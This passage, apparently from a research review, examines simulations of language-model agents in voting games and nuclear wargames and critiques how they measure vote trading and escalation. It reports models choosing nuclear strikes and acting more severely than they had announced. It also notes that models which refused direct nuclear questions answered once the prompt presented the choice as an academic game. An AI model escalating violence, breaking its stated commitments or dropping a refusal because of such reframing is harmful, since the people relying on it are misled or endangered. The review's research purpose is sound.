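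GPT-4.1 also tended to overlook whose votes it needed. Ali asked it for new final offers in the 12 conflict games under unanimity. With the standard instructions, the model proposed the compromise once. It did so nine times when the prompt counted who would gain from each plan and told the proposer to assume that voters support gains and oppose losses. Nobody voted on these offers, so they show only what the model would propose. If no attacks pass in Table A, an experimenter could add similar counts to the prompts to find out whether the subagents were unwilling to trade or hadn't noticed that each attack was one vote short.

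### One package, two possible histories

Under majority rule, the proposer's offer of 77, 33 and 71 would pass on sincere votes, because two parties gain from it. That could still involve an exchange of support, depending on what the plan contains. Suppose it combined two measures, X and Y. Here are two invented ways to divide the same gains and losses between them:

| | Proposer | Second party | Third party | Separate vote |
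|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, X | 40 | -4 | -3 | Fails |
| First version, Y | -4 | -5 | 32 | Fails |
| Second version, X | 18 | -4 | 14 | Passes |
| Second version, Y | 18 | -5 | 15 | Passes |
| Whole plan in either version | 36 | -9 | 29 | Passes |

In the first version, the proposer and the third party each accept a measure they dislike to get one they want. In the second, each wants both measures. The vote on the whole plan and the harm to the second party are the same in both versions. Ali's plans had no separate parts, so the 15 harmful deals can't show whether GPT-4.1 would trade support across issues.

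The study also used only two models for its main results, and the same model always played all three representatives. The majority-rule runs used only GPT-4.1. Ali's results don't show whether a committee of different models would be better or worse at finding compromises.

### Returned votes in a law-making game

Agents that vote repeatedly can return support they received earlier. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), language models wrote laws for dilemmas such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The agents could see all earlier votes. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, and a tie or an undecided vote earned 5 points each.

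Some groups contained ten agents, each running a different open model. Others contained five copies of one model. Hota and Jokinen measured reciprocity as

returned votes / opportunities to return a vote,

where an agent returns a vote by supporting someone who supported it in the previous round. The average was 0.16 in the mixed groups and 0.45 in the single-model groups.

Group size explains a little of this gap. An agent that votes at random picks a given colleague 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five. With the same correction for chance that the reciprocity statistic for subagents uses, the values are about 0.07 for the mixed groups and 0.31 for the single-model groups.

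Group size matters even more for edge density, the share of possible voting links that agents used. Ten agents with one vote each can use only 10 of the 90 possible links between them, or 0.11, and five agents can use only 5 of 20, or 0.25. These match the densities in the mixed and single-model groups, respectively. Hota and Jokinen interpret the higher density as denser support among copies, but the difference follows from the number of agents, however they vote.

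Those densities are exact only if votes for oneself count as links. If the reciprocity index counts them too, an agent that votes for itself twice in a row appears to return its own support. Some models often voted for themselves when grouped with their own copies. Llama 2 did so 87% of the time, while no model in the mixed groups exceeded 44%.

Copies may also return votes because they judge proposals alike. Suppose two copies favour strict liability rules and both keep proposing them. Each will vote for the other's rule every round, and the index will count these as returned votes even if neither copy noticed who had supported it. Agents in single-model groups repeated their previous vote 57% of the time, compared with 28% in mixed groups. This difference is consistent with either shared judgement or a stable alliance, and the index doesn't distinguish between them.

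The scoring gave agents little reason to form such alliances. If all five agents vote for themselves, each gets 5 points. If two take turns supporting each other while the other three vote for themselves, one of the pair wins every round, but each partner wins only half the time and so also averages 5 points. Taking turns raises their average only if someone else would otherwise have won. Agents also had no stake in what the laws did, so the game had no equivalent of security's loss from A1.

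Hota and Jokinen used formal tests only for the mixed groups, which completed 24 runs. Each single-model group completed four runs, one per dilemma, and its five agents were copies of the same model, so the runs lacked the independent variation the tests need. The comparison between 0.16 and 0.45 is therefore descriptive. A better comparison would use groups of the same size, exclude votes for oneself, repeat each single-model run many times, and reshuffle votes between runs to measure how much reciprocity arises by chance.

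### Tracing an agreement to its authors

Some composite agents have a chair that writes the final decision, so there are no individual votes to analyse. *Digital Pantheon* offers a way to find out whose demands survived. Its agents represented the N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld, the three parties that formed the Flemish government after the 2019 election. They negotiated 22 policy areas through another agent, which played the *formateur*, the politician who leads coalition talks, and drafted the agreement over four rounds.

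Another model then compared every measure in the final agreement with the parties' opening positions and manifestos. It sorted the measures into five classes, with these average shares over three simulations:

| Class | Where the measure came from | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One party's manifesto, unchanged in substance | 43.7% |
| Diluted | One party's manifesto, but weakened | 13.7% |
| Synthesised | Competing manifesto proposals merged into a new one | 13.7% |
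| Pipeline artefact | An opening position with no basis in a manifesto | 6.8% |
| Orphan | Neither a manifesto nor an opening position | 22.1% |

The paper also calls the third class "logrolling", but merging two proposals is closer to a compromise. If the N-VA accepted an Open Vld tax proposal in return for Open Vld's support on schools, both proposals could survive unchanged, and the model would classify both as direct. Searching only the synthesised measures for vote trades would miss that exchange.

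The tracing method could still help with subagents if the experimenter combined it with private ballots. Suppose a chair's plan contains attacks A1 and A3, and the method traces A1 to the sales subagent and A3 to the security subagent. If a majority rejects each attack in the private ballots, the plan combines two attacks that would have failed separately. The experimenter would then need to check the discussion to see whether the subagents had traded support or the chair had combined their proposals on its own.

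The N-VA got 40% of the traceable influence, against 31.8% for CD&V and 28.2% for Open Vld. The formateur, which chaired the talks, used the N-VA's fine-tuned model, though its prompt told it to act as a neutral broker. It also received a score for each party's voting power. The N-VA's lead could therefore come from bargaining, from the formateur's training or from the power scores. No human expert checked the model's classifications, but comparing the measures with the real 2019 agreement gave them some support. Three quarters of the orphan measures had no counterpart in that agreement, compared with 41% of the synthesised measures.

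*Digital Pantheon* suggests adding what the political scientist Robert Putnam called a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with outsiders and with their own side at the same time. Snyder's theory involves both levels, since domestic groups trade support and the resulting policies provoke other states. The conflict simulations include the outer level, relations between states.

### Eight nations and a severity score

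*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation of eight fictional nations over 14 days. Each nation had one agent that made all its decisions, and all eight agents in a run used the same model. Each day, an agent could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attacks. A separate model described the consequences.

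Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels, numbered x = 1 to 6, and scored each action as

2ˣ - 4.

De-escalation therefore scores -2, an action that keeps the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. The agents never saw these numbers. A nation's daily score was the sum over its actions, and the table gives averages from ten runs that began without a crisis:

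| Model | Escalation score | Non-violent escalations per run | Violent escalations per run | Nuclear actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 36.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 64.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 33.2 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-3.5 has a higher escalation score than GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, although GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions. GPT-4 made no violent escalations but scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat. This happens because the score adds up all actions, so many mild ones can outweigh a few severe ones. A voting experiment that used this score would therefore also need the number of actions at each severity level.

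GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 at the start to 26.02 at the end, an increase of 156% (the paper gives 256%). Average scores also rose for the other models in all three scenarios, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. All five models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The simulation is still useful as evidence that agents can escalate without factions, since each nation had only one decision-maker.

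### One model per nuclear power

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. Both then chose one of 30 actions at the same time, and their choices could differ from what they had announced. Payne gave the actions hidden values from -95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, with 0 for a return to the starting positions.

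Each model played 14 games. The table gives the share in which it reached each level:

| Model | 450 or above | 850 or above | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne describes every action valued at 450 (limited nuclear use) or higher as tactical use or worse, and by that definition 95% of the games involved nuclear use. But 850 and 950 stand for threats to launch a strategic strike, so a leader could enter the first column without firing a weapon. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war (1,000), but it reached that value twice because the simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game. A voting experiment with simulated accidents should likewise record the action the subagents approved separately from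 the one the software carried out.

With 14 games per model, the differences between models are uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for the rate of reaching 450 is 60% to 96% for Claude and 39% to 84% for GPT-5.2.

No leader ever chose any of the eight options below 0, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions unusually hard for the models, or that they feared for their reputations. Some of the escalation has a simpler explanation in the rules. The side that chose the higher-valued action gained territory, and a side won the game by gaining enough of it. The most severe threats also counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The leaders couldn't see the values, but they could see which earlier actions had gained territory. One of the seven scenarios also encouraged escalation by stating that the side that struck first would probably survive.

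GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest action was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) in games without a deadline and 900 in games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not account for the whole change. Even so, an experiment on support-trading should keep the deadline the same with and without trading, because subagents might otherwise approve more attacks because time is running out.

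Payne's comparison of announcements and actions is also relevant to promises between subagents. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at values below 200, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 were more severe than announced. This may mean that a model does what it announced until the stakes rise. But grouping the results by the action taken exaggerates the pattern, because an action much more severe than announced is likely to fall in a higher group. To avoid this, a voting experiment could group promises by what the subagent would lose by keeping them.

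Neither state had any internal politics. One leader's profile mentions that he consults advisers, and the rival's intelligence briefing describes those advisers as a military-industrial lobby that profits from confrontation. This lobby is close to one of Snyder's interest groups, but it appears only in a prompt and no agent played it, so it couldn't offer the leader support in return for a weapons programme.

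### Other scales and controls

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) notes that wargame studies often find a strong tendency to escalate and large differences between models. Some newer studies measure escalation differently. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds measures of legal and moral risk to Rivera and colleagues' method, which would help an experimenter distinguish an attack on a server from an attack on a hospital. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, the eight available actions correspond to event categories in a database of real crises, so researchers can compare the models' choices with what governments did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015.

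*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with human participants who faced the same options. One of its lists rates disruptive cyber operations against China as medium to high risk, one step below military operations. Nearly all of the hosting company's attacks would get that same rating, so a military scale is too coarse for them. The experimenter would need separate ratings for spreading a rumour, flooding a website and wiping a server.

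The design of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) may be a more useful template for the voting experiment. A language model advises a country through a crisis whose first nine rounds are already written, and it chooses an action only in the tenth. Only the language of the prompt varies, so earlier choices can't explain a difference between languages. An experimenter could script the early history of a dispute in the same way and vary only whether the subagents can trade votes on the next action.

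Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine made a choice when the prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game. This framing prevents missing answers, though it may also make the models choose to attack more often than they would in a working system.

### Cabinets without an enemy

A limited search for simulated cabinets and councils found two studies from 2024 that resemble the inside of a government. In *MegaAgent* (2024), a national leader recruits ministers for areas such as the economy, trade and finance. The ministers draft policies and pass them to an auditor. They have different responsibilities, but they cooperate on one document and have no rival country to attack. The simulated senators in *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024) do discuss a war, Russia's invasion of Ukraine.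 The researchers changed the scenario to encourage agreement between the parties, and experts scored how believable the debates were, but the debates didn't commit the country to an action.

The table shows how the main studies divide the problem between them:

| Study | Who decides for the group or state | Separate votes on several issues | Attacks on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | Three representatives | No, one vote on one plan | No |
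| Hota and Jokinen | Five or ten agents | Yes, one law per round | No |
| *Digital Pantheon* | Three parties and a formateur | No, the formateur drafts the text | No |
| Rivera and colleagues | One model per nation | No | Yes |
| Payne | One model per state | No | Yes |

The voting studies include no outsiders to attack, so they can't show whether models would support actions they might otherwise refuse as part of a trade. In the conflict studies, a state with one decision-maker has no internal majority for a trade to override, so its aggression can't result from logrolling.

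It would be tempting to fill the gap by replacing one of Payne's leaders with three subagents and comparing the result with his figures. That comparison could be badly misleading, as these invented rates of nuclear use show:

| Who controls the state | Games with nuclear use |
|---|---|
| One model | 85% |
| Three subagents that can't trade | 50% |
| Three subagents that can trade | 70% |

The trading subagents look restrained next to the single model, but they use nuclear weapons in 20 percentage points more games than the same subagents do when they can't trade. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of trading, because the first also includes the effect of dividing the decision among three subagents with different objectives.

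The scenario must also leave room for nuclear use to increase. If subagents that couldn't trade support already used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, trading could add at most five percentage points. One of Payne's games would be a better starting point. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played out a dispute over the loyalty of allies for 40 turns, with no deadline, and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. If subagents running that model were equally restrained without trading, an increase once they could trade would be easy to see.
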